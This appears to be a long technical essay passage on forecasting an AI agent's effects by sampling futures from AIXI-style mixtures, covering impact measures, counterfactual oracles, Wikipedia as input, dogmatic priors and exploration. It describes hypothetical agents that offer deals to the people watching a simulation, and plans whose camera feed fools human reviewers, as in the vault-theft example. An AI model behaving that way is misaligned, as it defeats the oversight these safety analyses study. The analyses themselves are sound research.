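One way to look for effects that seems to need less computation is to draw a single deterministic program from AIXI's mixture, run it on both the proposed plan and a plan of doing nothing, and list the differences. This works very well for a simple machine. In a world with weather, the list soon includes almost everything, because a slight disturbance of the air today can change which storms occur some weeks later. One run might contain a hurricane that the other lacks, even though the plan makes hurricanes no more likely.

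Armstrong and Levinstein discuss a similar case with an election. The AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast. Partly because of this, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins by that one vote. The breakfast had a large effect, but they argue that it shouldn't count as a high impact, since many other small things could have swung such a close election. They therefore count only the changes that one could predict in advance from knowing that the AI is on. If Alice wins in half of the futures with the AI and half of those without it, the impact on the election is zero, even if the two futures in a particular pair have different winners.

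Whether an effect counts as chaotic then depends on the predictor. An AI that could foresee the voter's response and served apricots to elect Alice would raise her chances well above one half, and the measure would reflect that. A weaker predictor would give Alice the same chances after either breakfast, so it would score the same act as harmless.

### What the measure leaves unsolved

R doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, so a cure for cancer would count as an enormous impact. The designers could start with a very large μ, at which the AI does nothing, and lower it until the AI does something useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein consider this unsafe. The AI might do nothing through a million small reductions and then behave dangerously after the next. There may be no safe value of μ, because even the news that an AI did something could influence later research and economic policy.

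They also point out that the AI calculates R with its own probability estimates and might alter the part of itself that makes them. Several AIs that each have a low impact could together have a large one. They propose a remedy for this combined impact but describe it as a patch, and warn that people stop patching when they can no longer think of reasons why an idea is unsafe, which may be before it is safe.

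People who only inspect the two sets of futures don't need a value for μ, because they judge the changes themselves. However, they still depend on the predictor's probabilities being accurate.

A useful AI also has to tell people something, and any coherent message is strong evidence that the AI is on. Armstrong and Levinstein's simplest solution is to leave the message out of the comparison. The penalty still applies to any other influence the AI has on the world, but it doesn't limit the message's effects.

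### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The message could well be a forecast. In a 2012 discussion, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, the commenter Viliam_Bur imagined a patient who asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that there is no way, that the patient will soon die in terrible pain, and that this report is 99.999 percent reliable. The patient despairs and kills himself, which makes the answer come true and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

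Another commenter objected that the program had failed by its own standard, since it had said the disease would not go away. Viliam_Bur replied that he meant a program that looks for the easiest answer among those that turn out to be technically correct. Another objection was that programmers would have to build in this behaviour deliberately, because an ordinary tool would work out the answer first and then decide how to present it. But somebody pointed out that a general predictor might take its own output into account by default, as one more part of the world that it has a lot of data about.

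Hibbard considered a related danger, which is that the simulator's model of the world may include the fact that people have built a simulator to test AIs. The simulated agent could then place a written or spoken message in its world, offering to work for the viewers in reality if they change the simulation in its favour. Hibbard therefore requires every run to finish before anyone looks at it, and sets the agent's utility to zero after the end date, so nothing viewers do after reading the offer can raise the agent's score. He also noted that simulations running at the same time could influence each other through the people watching, and he did not claim to have fully solved the problem. In his view, the greatest risk was that users might be tempted to let the system act in the real world on their behalf.

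Hibbard's rule removes the agent's reason to manipulate the viewers, but the viewers still respond to what they see. If the runs show an epidemic and people cancel the project, the epidemic never happens. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that we want forecasts of risks to be self-defeating in this way. A problem arises when a system is rewarded for how accurate its forecast turns out to be after people have read it.

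Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, illustrate this with companies whose profits depend partly on predictions of those profits. When investors read a prediction, the company's profit becomes 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 percent of the predicted figure. If a company would have earned 6 and the program predicts 6, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The program would have to predict 10.5 to be accurate, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, and 6.3 of that profit would come from the prediction itself.

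Their solution is the counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system that predicts what happens if nobody reads its answer. It works as follows:

1. The oracle produces an answer o to a question about some quantity F, such as a company's profit.
2. With a small probability, a random event E (an "erasure") hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for accuracy, for example by −(F − o)².
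3. Otherwise the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can receive reward only after an erasure, so its best answer is the expected value of F given E. Nobody reads o after an erasure, so o cannot influence F. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) diagrams the actual world alongside the world in which the answer goes unread, and finds that the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world because nothing there affects its reward. This assumes that nobody, including the oracle, can tamper with the automatic scoring.

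Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Its error went to zero in the cases where nobody saw its answer, but not in the other cases, because the network kept predicting 6 for a company that then earned 7.8.

So this design sacrifices accuracy about the world in which people use the oracle. The oracle also learns slowly, since only erasures provide feedback. If one answer in a hundred is erased, 10,000 questions provide feedback only 100 times. An automatic system must be able to check the answers, which rules out questions like "Will this make people's lives better?". And after an erasure, people must not ask a second oracle the same question, or the first may predict a world in which they read the second one's answer.

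Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking this oracle whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people actually test the treatment when its answer is erased. The same presumably applies to any plan, so to learn whether a plan would be a disaster, people have to be prepared to carry it out occasionally without having seen the oracle's warning.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids real erasures by having the system plan in an imagined world where the screen always stays blank. The history then contains no blank screens to learn from, so the paper suggests using occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that answer tells them as little about the current question as a blank screen would.

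## Feeding the agent Wikipedia

The commenter itaibn0 suggested including all of Wikipedia in AIXI's input. AIXI's sampled futures would then include later versions of Wikipedia, where people could read about what its actions had led to.

Suppose a government wants to protect a valley from floods. It could build a dam (plan A) or move two villages to higher ground (plan B). AIXI has received the full text of Wikipedia every day for some years, and someone now samples 100 versions dated ten years ahead under each plan. The river's article describes a severe flood in 5 of the plan A versions and 20 of the plan B versions. But the article on a local fish, which nobody had asked about, describes it as extinct in 30 of the plan A versions and only 4 of the plan B versions.

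Sampling future versions of Wikipedia would be better than sampling months of camera images, because the editors in each sampled future would already have decided what was worth writing about. An ordinary program can list the articles that differ between the plans more often than chance would explain, and a person can then read those.

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize* proposes a new prediction contest based on much the same idea. Programs would train on today's Wikipedia and then try to predict the next month's or year's edits. The proposal argues that this would test a partial model of the world, because a program has to anticipate which topics will grow and which facts will go out of date, whereas predicting a frozen encyclopedia mostly tests local regularities in the text. That seems right, since it is hard to predict changes to an article about a river for long without predicting anything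 about the river.

### What the text saves the agent from learning

One can give an agent a world model either by placing it in the history as data and leaving the mixture alone, or by writing it as an environment program that the agent uses instead of the mixture.

Data help because hypotheses can reuse them. Suppose the text includes a street map that takes a million bits to describe, and the agent will later drive a robot through that city. Every program that fits the history has to reproduce the map, so it already contains those million bits. To predict the robot's camera images, the program needs only about 30 more bits to locate the map in a text of a billion characters, plus some rules for turning maps into views. An agent that had never received the map would have to learn the streets from its wrong predictions.

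Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, proved a bound on the errors that remain after some data x. Let μ be the true distribution and ξ the mixture. For any computable μ, any x and any continuation y,

log₂ [μ(y | x) / ξ(y | x)] ≤ K∗(μ | x) + K(⌈d(x)⌉), where d(x) = log₂ [ξ(x) / μ(x)],

up to an additive constant. It follows that the total squared error over all future steps, averaged over the futures that μ might produce after x, is at most the right-hand side times ln 2. (The bound given earlier for the whole sequence has an extra factor of one half, because it counts only the error on a 0 and not the equal error on a 1.)

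K∗(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs μ after reading some beginning of x, without any information about where x ends. The program isn't given the length of x because the length can reveal things about μ that the contents of x don't. Consider a sequence of zeros that changes to ones forever after some number of steps. If x ends just before the first 1, a program given the length of x can work out the whole sequence, so the ordinary conditional complexity is close to zero. But if the number of zeros is a typical 20-bit number, the mixture gives the first 1 a probability of about one in a million or less, because nothing in the zeros indicates that the change comes at that step rather than another.

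The other term concerns how atypical the data are. The randomness deficiency d(x) is 20 if the data were about a million times as probable under the mixture as under the truth, which has a chance of at most one in a million. If a fair coin comes up heads 100 times in a row, d is a little below 100, and the mixture predicts more heads. But the mixture also contains the hypothesis that the coin became fair after 100 tosses, so it can recover quickly. The bound therefore depends on d only through its complexity, here about 13 bits.

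Suppose the robot's map takes 1,000,000 bits and everything else in the true distribution takes 5,000. Before any data arrive, the limit on the total squared error is 1,005,000 × ln 2, or about 697,000. Once the history contains the map, a program might need 1,000 bits to find and use it, plus the same 5,000 for everything else. The true distribution gave this text a probability of 1 and the mixture gave it about 2^(−1,000,000), so d is about minus a million, and describing d takes at most about 40 bits. The new limit is 6,040 × ln 2, or about 4,200.

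The saving can be even larger. Chernov and colleagues consider a sequence that repeats one random image of 512 × 512 pixels forever. The bound for the whole sequence allows about 6.3 million errors, though any reasonable predictor would expect the image to repeat after seeing it a few times. Their bound allows only a constant number of errors after the first image.

Like the earlier bounds, this one applies only to actions the agent takes, so a record of the past can't determine what an untried action would do.

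### A fixed model in place of the mixture

Before introducing AIXI, Hutter describes an agent whose fixed model is the true distribution μ. The agent chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under μ, and Hutter considers this problem formally solved apart from the computation. If the environment is deterministic, the agent can check every possible course of action in advance. Futures sampled from this agent's model have the right frequencies from the start.

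Wikipedia is not a model of this kind, because an encyclopedia doesn't respond to actions. Its article on the river may give the average flow, but someone would still have to write a program to calculate the flow behind a half-built dam.

If that program is wrong, the agent can't correct it. Suppose the model predicts that a pump fails on 10 percent of days, but it actually fails on 30 percent. Each day adds a squared error of 0.04 for failure and another 0.04 for no failure, so the total is 80 after 1,000 days and 800 after 10,000, and it grows without limit. In a mixture, a program with the correct rate would overtake this model after about 90 days on average, even if it were 20 bits longer. The fixed model might also give probability zero to something that then happens. Its next forecast would then be undefined, because computing it requires dividing by zero.

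An ideal agent can avoid this risk if its mixture gives half of the weight to the supplied model and divides the other half among all programs as usual. If the model is right, the total squared error is at most ln 2, or about 0.69. A wrong model raises the limit on the error by the same amount, because every other program has half its usual weight.

This protects the agent only where the model's errors would show up in the history. Suppose the model is wrong about what happens when a dam breaks, and no dam has broken yet. The model keeps its half of the weight and still dominates the forecasts for that event. If the correct alternative needs a program 1,000 bits longer, the history has to contain about 1,000 bits of evidence in its favor before the two have equal weight.

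### Where Wikipedia and the world differ

In the bound by Chernov and colleagues, the true distribution is the process that produces the agent's percepts. With Wikipedia as the input, that process includes the editors. If they never write about some region, a text that omits it is typical, and d stays small. So with enough text the agent will forecast future text well, but that doesn't guarantee that the text describes the world accurately.

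Wikipedia's editors leave out most of what happens. A secret weapons programme has no article, and neither does a family that is unhappy in its new village. Plan B could make ten thousand people slightly miserable without changing a sentence of Wikipedia. Unless Yudkowsky's grandmother were famous, Wikipedia wouldn't mention the loss of her music collection.

Articles also take time to write. *Meet the Wikimedians of the Year 2026!* (2026), on Wikimedia's news site Diff, profiles Jules\*, a French editor who has made almost 400,000 edits and can spend several months on a single article. Some events get an article within minutes, but a slow decline in fish stocks may not get one until somebody studies it. Sampling later versions can allow for this delay, but it also gives other events more time to affect the article, which makes the plan's own effect harder to see.

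Some of Wikipedia's text is false. According to Diff, Jules\* spends much of his time reverting vandalism and fighting undisclosed paid editing. A good predictor of Wikipedia will also predict vandalism and paid edits. If the river's article contains a false claim on one day in a hundred, about one sampled version in a hundred should contain one. The contest proposal suggests filtering out vandalism and obvious edit wars, which is sensible, but a filter would miss false claims that nobody knows how to recognise.

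A plan may change what Wikipedia says about its effects. Suppose plan A leads the construction company to pay people to remove mentions of the dying fish from Wikipedia. The samples will then correctly predict an article that doesn't mention them. If the government picks the plan whose future Wikipedia reads best, it may well pick the plan with the best publicity rather than the best effects. Giving the agent every article's edit history would expose some of the deletions, but not facts that the company kept from the editors in the first place.

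Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analyse a similar failure in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI operates a vault's machinery to protect a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions, and a planner searches for a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. One such sequence lets a thief take the diamond and put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond, even though the real one has been stolen.

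The predictor's internal calculations may well include the theft, so Christiano, Cotra and Xu ask how to train another program, a reporter, to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" from those calculations. The obvious training examples are cases in which people know the answer, but two different reporters do equally well on them. One uses the predictor's calculations to determine whether the diamond is there, while the other works out what a person who watched the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video would fool people, and in those cases people can't supply a correct answer.

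Wikipedia has many old errors that editors later corrected. Training on these would rule out a reporter that just repeats the current article, but it wouldn't rule out one that gives whatever the article will eventually say after all corrections. That second reporter is right in every training example, but it would be wrong wherever an article has a mistake that nobody ever finds.

### Locating the input

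AIXI receives the Wikipedia text as a string of bits, with no indication of where it comes from. A program that simulates a world must therefore also specify which part of that world becomes the agent's input.

Picking out one of N possibilities takes log₂ N bits. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres and an age of about 4 × 10^17 seconds, so specifying one cubic metre takes 268 bits and specifying one second takes another 58. Adding these 326 bits to the program divides its weight by about 10^98. The rules for reading characters off whatever is there make the program longer still.

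A long text easily makes up for these 326 bits. If a simulated world improves the prediction of each character by just a thousandth of a bit, it recovers them after 326,000 characters, the combined length of a few long articles. The improvement also has to make up for the bits that describe the world itself, which may be far more numerous. A program could do without coordinates by searching its simulated world for the first few hundred characters of the text, which it has to reproduce anyway.

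The harder problem is that the same text is on Wikipedia's servers, on websites that copy it, on the operators' disk, and in the cable that leads to the agent. A program that reads any of these can fit the history. Each program's weight depends on how briefly it can specify its source.

These programs can predict different futures. If the operators' daily download stops working next year, a program that reads the servers will keep returning new articles, while one that reads the disk will return the same old text every day. If a plan overwrites the file on the disk, only programs that read the disk or the cable will show the overwritten version. So when the river's article hasn't changed in some samples, the river may be fine, or those samples may come from programs that read a copy that is no longer updated.

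The history can distinguish some of these programs. If a download failed in the past, the servers and the cable carried different text that day, and the programs that read the servers lose weight. This corrects the forecast of what the agent will receive, but it doesn't help people who wanted to know what would be on the servers.

### How well programs predict this text today

Programmers have competed for twenty years to predict Wikipedia with ordinary programs. The Hutter Prize, which Hutter funds, rewards programs that losslessly compress the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia of 3 March 2006 into fewer bytes than before.

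Better predictions make a compressed file smaller, so its size measures how well a program predicts the text. A character to which the program gives probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits, so a character with probability one half takes 1 bit and one with probability one eighth takes 3. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that arithmetic coding can store a long text in within a couple of bits of the sum of these lengths.

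The Hutter Prize counts the size of the decompression program along with that of the compressed file, so an entrant gains nothing by hiding the text in the program. The rules also forbid outside data and GPUs, and limit memory to 10 gigabytes. The total size is an upper bound on the text's Kolmogorov complexity, up to a constant that depends on the choice of machine.

As of June 2026, the record listed in the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* was still 110,793,128 bytes, set by Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll in September 2024. This is about 5 percent less than the best result of 2019. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* ranks programs on the same text without the prize's hardware limits. *tufazip* (He, 2026) took second place there in September 2026 with 105,388,353 bytes. It predicts the text with a neural network of 163 million parameters that keeps training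 during compression. The decompressor repeats the same training as it restores the text, so the archive only has to include the network's starting point, which takes about 4.3 megabytes.

Hardware makes a large difference. Downing (2026) reports in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* that tufazip needs two Nvidia B200 GPUs and about a week, and that a dozen programs can now beat it by combining a neural network with other methods.

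| Program | Total size in bytes | Bits per character | Average probability of the correct character |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, a common older program | 322,630,796 | 2.58 | 17% |
| fx2-cmix, the prize record | 110,793,128 | 0.89 | 54% |
| nncp, first in Mahoney's ranking in March 2026 | 107,261,318 | 0.86 | 55% |
| tufazip | 105,388,353 | 0.84 | 56% |

(The table treats each byte as one character, which is nearly true of English text, and the averages are geometric means.)

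A program that gives the correct next character a probability of more than one half has found a great deal of structure in Wikipedia. But bits per character counts every bit saved equally, whatever the text is about, and most of the characters in an article are a matter of spelling, grammar and formatting. If a program learned to predict the outcomes of 1,000 wars, elections and epidemics, giving each correct outcome a probability of 99 percent instead of 50, it would save about one bit per outcome, or 123 bytes in all. That is roughly a millionth of the size of the record file, while the prize requires an improvement of one percent.

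Some of the progress is also specific to this file. In *About the Test Data*, Mahoney notes a highly compressible stretch of nearly uniform articles. The rules allow a program to fail on every other text, and *fx2-cmix* sorts the articles into an order that suits its predictor. Articles that nobody has written yet can't be sorted this way. A compressor also predicts each character from the correct preceding text, while a program that samples a future version of Wikipedia has to continue from its own guesses.

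There is some evidence that the skill carries over to new text. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) reports 0.723 bits per byte on a document published after its language model's training cutoff, so the model could not have memorised it. However, the document may have contained little news, and most of its characters would be easy to predict even if it contained a lot. Scoring only the later edits to Wikipedia, as the contest proposal suggests, would be a better test of whether programs can forecast events. But the edits would show only what followed from the plans that people carried out, so if the government builds the dam, they can't be used to check the forecast for plan B.

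## Actions the agent has never taken

If the government builds the dam, the forecast for moving the two villages still comes from programs tested only against the history of the dam, no matter how long that history grows.

In the three-program example, the agent had pressed L three times and received a 1 each time, and the predicted probability of a 1 after R was 4/7. Suppose it presses L a fourth time and receives another 1. This rules out q3, which would have returned 0. The remaining programs are q1, which always returns 1, and q2, which returns 1 after L and 0 after R. They are weighted 2 : 1, so the predicted probability of a 1 after R rises to 2/3. It stays at 2/3 however many more times the agent presses L, because q1 and q2 return the same percept after every L.

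The figure of 2/3 comes entirely from the lengths of the two programs, 3 bits and 4 bits. If q1 took 4 bits on another universal machine and q2 took 3, the forecast would settle at 1/3. By the time the forecast settles, the agent perfectly predicts the result of pressing L on both machines.

In general, the ratio of two programs' posterior weights is the ratio of their prior weights times the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the history. If they gave the history the same probability, the posterior ratio equals the prior ratio, so data about L can never change the relative weights of two programs that differ only on R. A full mixture has many more programs, and data about L can still change its forecast for R by removing programs that predict both, as the fourth press did here.

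### Forecasts on the path taken and off it

The convergence theorems for AIXI have the same limitation. Define the value of a policy as its expected reward, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let V_ξ^π be the value of policy π according to the mixture, and V_μ^π its value in the true environment. Leike proves that if the agent follows π, then with probability 1

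V_ξ^π(history) − V_μ^π(history) → 0.

The policy in this formula has to be the one that produced the history. Another policy may be far better in the true environment, but an agent that underestimates it won't follow it or learn its real value. Leike proves the same kind of convergence for an agent that keeps a single best model, as Hibbard's simulator does, but again only for the policy the agent follows.

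AIXI tends to take an action when its forecast for that action is too optimistic, and the next percepts then correct the forecast. But it avoids actions whose forecasts are too pessimistic, so those errors go uncorrected.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example in which this happens under a reasonable prior. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from that step on. The prior assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never giving a reward and 1/4 to it giving 1 from the first step, and spreads the remaining 1/4 over all later steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, one early try is worthwhile because it raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and receives nothing, the probability that action 1 will never give a reward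 rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent takes action 0 from then on.

Now suppose action 1 starts to give a reward at step 1,000. If someone samples futures for it at step 2,000, fewer than one sample in a hundred will show an immediate reward, although the action is certain to give one.

### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much damage the prior can do. Take any computable policy π, however foolish, a small number ε, and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. Then define an environment ν with two rules:

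- As long as the agent acts as π prescribes, ν returns percepts with the same probabilities as ξ.
- Once the agent departs from π, ν returns a blank observation and zero reward for ever.

The new mixture is

ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ.

It still gives every environment program some weight, so it is a legitimate universal mixture. Leike and Hutter call the prior behind it dogmatic.

With ε = 0.01, the two parts have weights of 0.5 and 0.005, a ratio of 100 to 1. While the agent follows π, both parts give every percept the same probability, so the ratio never changes. The agent remains 99 percent certain that any departure leads to permanent zero reward, so a departure can be worth at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. AIXI therefore follows π as long as it expects a value above 0.01 from doing so, and never receives the percept that would refute ν.

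For example, in a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI may stick to a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half right. Leike's later version of the construction pairs each hypothesis with a copy that punishes the agent for departing from the policy, and gives the copy most of the hypothesis's weight.

Suppose someone samples futures in which the robot sends an email that π forbids. In about 99 of 100 samples, the robot's cameras go blank and stay blank, so those samples give no information about the email's effects. Checking the agent's past forecasts wouldn't reveal the problem, because ξ′ and ξ make identical forecasts as long as the agent follows π.

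A careful reader might still get suspicious, since the same thing happens in the samples for every other departure from π, such as sending the permitted email with one comma missing. But the construction needs zero reward only to control the agent. ν could mislead a reader by continuing with any computable sequence of percepts. For example, it could copy ξ until the government moves the villages, and then return ten years of Wikipedia in which the move goes smoothly. Such a program doesn't have to be designed to deceive anyone, as long as it is short on the machine in use.

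Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior, which makes plans impossible to compare for the first m steps. Its machine reads m extra bits before each program and swaps the agent's two actions at every step where the extra bit is 1. All strings of extra bits have equal weight, so every action has an even chance of being swapped, and the forecast for those steps is the same whatever the agent does. Samples for the dam and for moving the villages would then show floods equally often during those steps, even if the agent had already taken the actions in both plans many times.

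### What a record of other people's actions changes

AIXI may never have pressed R itself, but its input could include a detailed record of people doing so. Such a record helps a great deal in testing ordinary hypotheses. If it shows that a thousand people pressed R and received a 1, the agent can discard every program in which R returns 0 to everybody.

A record of other people pressing R without harm does not correct the dogmatic prior. The agent receives the record as percepts, and ν assigns those percepts the same probabilities as ξ does, so ν still has 99 percent of the weight after a million such reports.

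Less extreme exceptions also fit the record perfectly, such as a program in which R returns 1 to other people and 0 to this agent. If the exception takes 20 extra bits, the program has about a millionth of the weight of the same program without it, which is small enough to ignore. On a machine where the exception takes only 3 extra bits, it appears in one sample out of nine.

Such exceptions need not make a program longer, because AIXI's formalism already treats the agent differently from everybody else. The agent's actions arrive on a separate input, while other people's actions appear in the text. A program that simulates a world full of people pressing buttons needs extra code to connect the input R with one of those buttons. As long as the agent has only pressed L, a program without that code fits the history equally well and may be shorter. It might ignore the agent's actions altogether,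 as q1 does. Samples from such a program show the same future for every plan, so a reader could easily mistake a drastic plan for a harmless one.

The record is also of limited use for actions of a new kind. Suppose the government, which has records of thousands of dams, considers releasing a genetically engineered fish into the river. Programs that predict how known species behave from their genes and food supply will also produce a forecast for the new one, without having to be any longer. But two such programs may make the same predictions for every known species and different predictions for this one. If only one of them predicts that the new fish will wipe out the others, the extinction appears in 1 of 33 samples when that program is 5 bits longer than its rival, and in 32 of 33 when it is 5 bits shorter.

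### Trying things out

Pressing R once would distinguish q1 from q2. But a full mixture also contains programs that change the effect of R at some later step, so an agent would have to keep retesting R to be sure.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards for such an agent. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, its value approaches the best value still attainable from its current position. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the shortfall goes to zero only on average over time. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no computable agent meets either standard in the class of all deterministic computable environments. AIXI, which isn't computable, doesn't meet them either, but several modified versions of it do better by exploring more.

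One of them uses Thompson sampling, which means acting on environments drawn from the posterior. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that this agent's expected shortfall goes to zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends Thompson sampling as a remedy for dogmatic priors. It helps with the prior above because about one draw in a hundred picks an environment other than ν. Once the agent departs from π and receives an ordinary percept, ν is ruled out.

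However, the agent only tries policies that are optimal for some environment it has drawn. In the three-program example, if the percept is the reward, pressing L is optimal under both q1 and q2. Thompson sampling can therefore press L forever, and the forecast for R stays at 2/3. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that in some classes of environments their agent doesn't learn to predict the results of policies it isn't following.

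BayesExp, an agent Lattimore introduced in 2013, calculates how much information about its environment it can expect to gain from the most informative policy. If that amount exceeds a threshold, the agent explores by following that policy for a whole planning horizon. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward for one step. The threshold falls towards zero over time. In the example, BayesExp expects to gain about 0.92 bits of information from pressing R, so it presses R once the threshold falls below that. The agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if its planning horizon grows more slowly than its age. Leike and colleagues note that this kind of exploration also leads to correct forecasts for policies the agent doesn't follow.

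*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) goes further with an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal under reasonable discounting, but Inq acts partly at random. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores less and less often but never stops permanently. Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length m. It takes the next step of an expedition with a probability proportional to the information it expects from the whole expedition, up to a maximum of 1/(m²(m + 1)).

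Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, provided that it doesn't become ever more farsighted. An intermediate result in their proof is more useful for sampling futures. For any fixed m, Inq's forecasts for every m-step plan converge to the truth with probability 1, including plans it doesn't intend to carry out.

The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes, and it may take extremely long. Inq decides at each step whether to continue an expedition. For a ten-step expedition, each decision to continue has a probability of at most 1/1,100, so the chance of completing it through these decisions alone is at most about one in 10^30. In tests on small grid worlds, an approximation of Inq did about as well as BayesExp, and better than Thompson sampling on the larger grid, though the agents planned only six steps ahead.

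### Actions that cannot be undone

An exploring agent may have to break a dam to learn what happens when one breaks. Cohen and colleagues (2020) prove that this problem extends to every strongly asymptotically optimal agent, not just existing designs. If the true environment offers no way to receive nearly maximal rewards for ever, then with probability 1 every conceivable event either happens or becomes inaccessible to such an agent. When the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning so restricted that it can no longer bring about its destruction.

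The proof reverses the construction behind the dogmatic prior. If the agent has tried something dangerous 50 times and then stops for good, some computable environment matches everything it has seen but gives maximal reward forever after a 51st try. Never trying again would be suboptimal in that environment, so an agent that is optimal in the long run in every environment has to try again. The same argument applies after each further try. If every try carries at least a 1 percent risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 459 tries is below 1 percent, and it goes to zero as the tries continue.

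One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. Asymptotic optimality would have required him to test this by jumping, but he never did, and it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

The definition doesn't count the damage, because it compares the agent's reward only with the most it could still get from its current situation. An agent that has destroyed itself receives zero reward whatever it does, so it counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues bound the total reward that Thompson sampling loses, but only in environments where an agent can recover from its mistakes.

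Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor, possibly a human, choose its actions. It defers to the mentor less and less often, and in the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor. This approach also avoids one weakness of written records, because the mentor's actions go through the agent's own input and so test the programs that treat this input as special. But if the mentor never breaks a dam, the forecasts for a broken dam still depend on the prior. Irreversible actions matter most to a person who wants to inspect a plan before anyone carries it out, and exploration can correct the forecasts for these actions only by taking them and causing the damage.

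### Whether a natural machine would help

A defender of the universal prior can reply that these problems depend on contrived machines, and that nobody would choose a machine on which the shortest programs penalize every departure from some arbitrary policy. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their constructions are unnatural, and hope that their results will guide the search for a natural one.

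Markus Müller tried to find a natural universal machine by ranking machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. One could instead require short translators between the chosen machine and a reference machine, but then somebody has to choose the reference machine. The requirement might not even exclude dogmatic priors. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine can run any program of the ordinary machine with 7 extra bits. A translator in the other direction takes about as many bits as a description of the ordinary machine, π and ε, which may not be many if π is a simple policy such as "always press L".

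I would separate two claims here, because the reply seems right about one of them.

Probably no machine chosen in good faith would make an agent 99 percent certain of such punishments. On an ordinary machine, a program that applies the same laws to every action tends to be shorter than one with a special clause for R, so forecasts for untried actions that resemble familiar ones may often be good.

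A natural machine would not necessarily make forecasts for untried actions reliable in general. Switching between two sensible programming languages can easily change the difference in length between two programs by 10 bits, which changes the odds by a factor of about 1,000. A natural machine would not restore the missing guarantee either. As Leike reports, Laurent Orseau proved that for every universal prior there is a computable environment in which AIXI eventually falls short of the best value by 1/2 and never catches up. The agent settles for a strategy that seems good enough and stops exploring, and then the environment changes.

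Anyone using sampled futures could at least draw them under several reasonable machines. If the forecast for R is 2/3 on one machine and 1/3 on another, the history isn't enough to settle the question. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because all the machines might give the most weight to the same wrong program.

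## Forecasts that include the agent itself

Most of the sampled futures so far have followed a fixed plan. But an agent that runs for a year will take many actions that nobody listed in advance. It also occupies a building, draws power and can break down. AIXI's mixture leaves all of this out, because its programs receive the agent's actions as input and assign them no probabilities.

One could instead use a joint model, a mixture of programs that generate the whole history, including both actions and percepts. Sampling a program and running it would then show both what the agent does and what results. This method fails badly if the model treats the agent's own actions as evidence about the world.

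### The hidden coin

Somebody flips a coin behind a screen. Pressing L wins if the coin lands heads, and pressing R wins if it lands tails. An expert who can see the coin plays a thousand rounds and presses the winning button every time. The record shows only the presses and the results, and in it a win follows every press of either button.

An agent that can't see the coin then takes the expert's place. It should expect to win half the time. But a joint model that has learned from the record calculates

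P(win | L) = P(heads | L) × 1 + P(tails | L) × 0 = 1,

because the expert pressed L only when the coin showed heads. The model also predicts a certain win after R. The agent picked its button blindly, yet its choice counts as proof of what the coin shows.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analyse a game of this form, with a prize in one box and a frog in the other. They call the error a self-delusion. Their correction is to treat the agent's action as an intervention, written do(L), which cuts the link from the coin to the button. The press then leaves the probability of heads where it was:

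P(win | do(L)) = P(heads) × 1 + P(tails) × 0 = 1/2.

They also tried both calculations on a game with five levers. The best lever pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. An imperfect expert pulls the best lever 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. An agent that doesn't know which lever is best imitates this expert for 20 rounds. When the agent treated its own pulls as evidence about which lever was best, it settled on a wrong lever in two runs out of three. In one of those runs it pulled the third lever 19 times, although it won only five rounds. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it ended up pulling mostly the best lever in all three runs.

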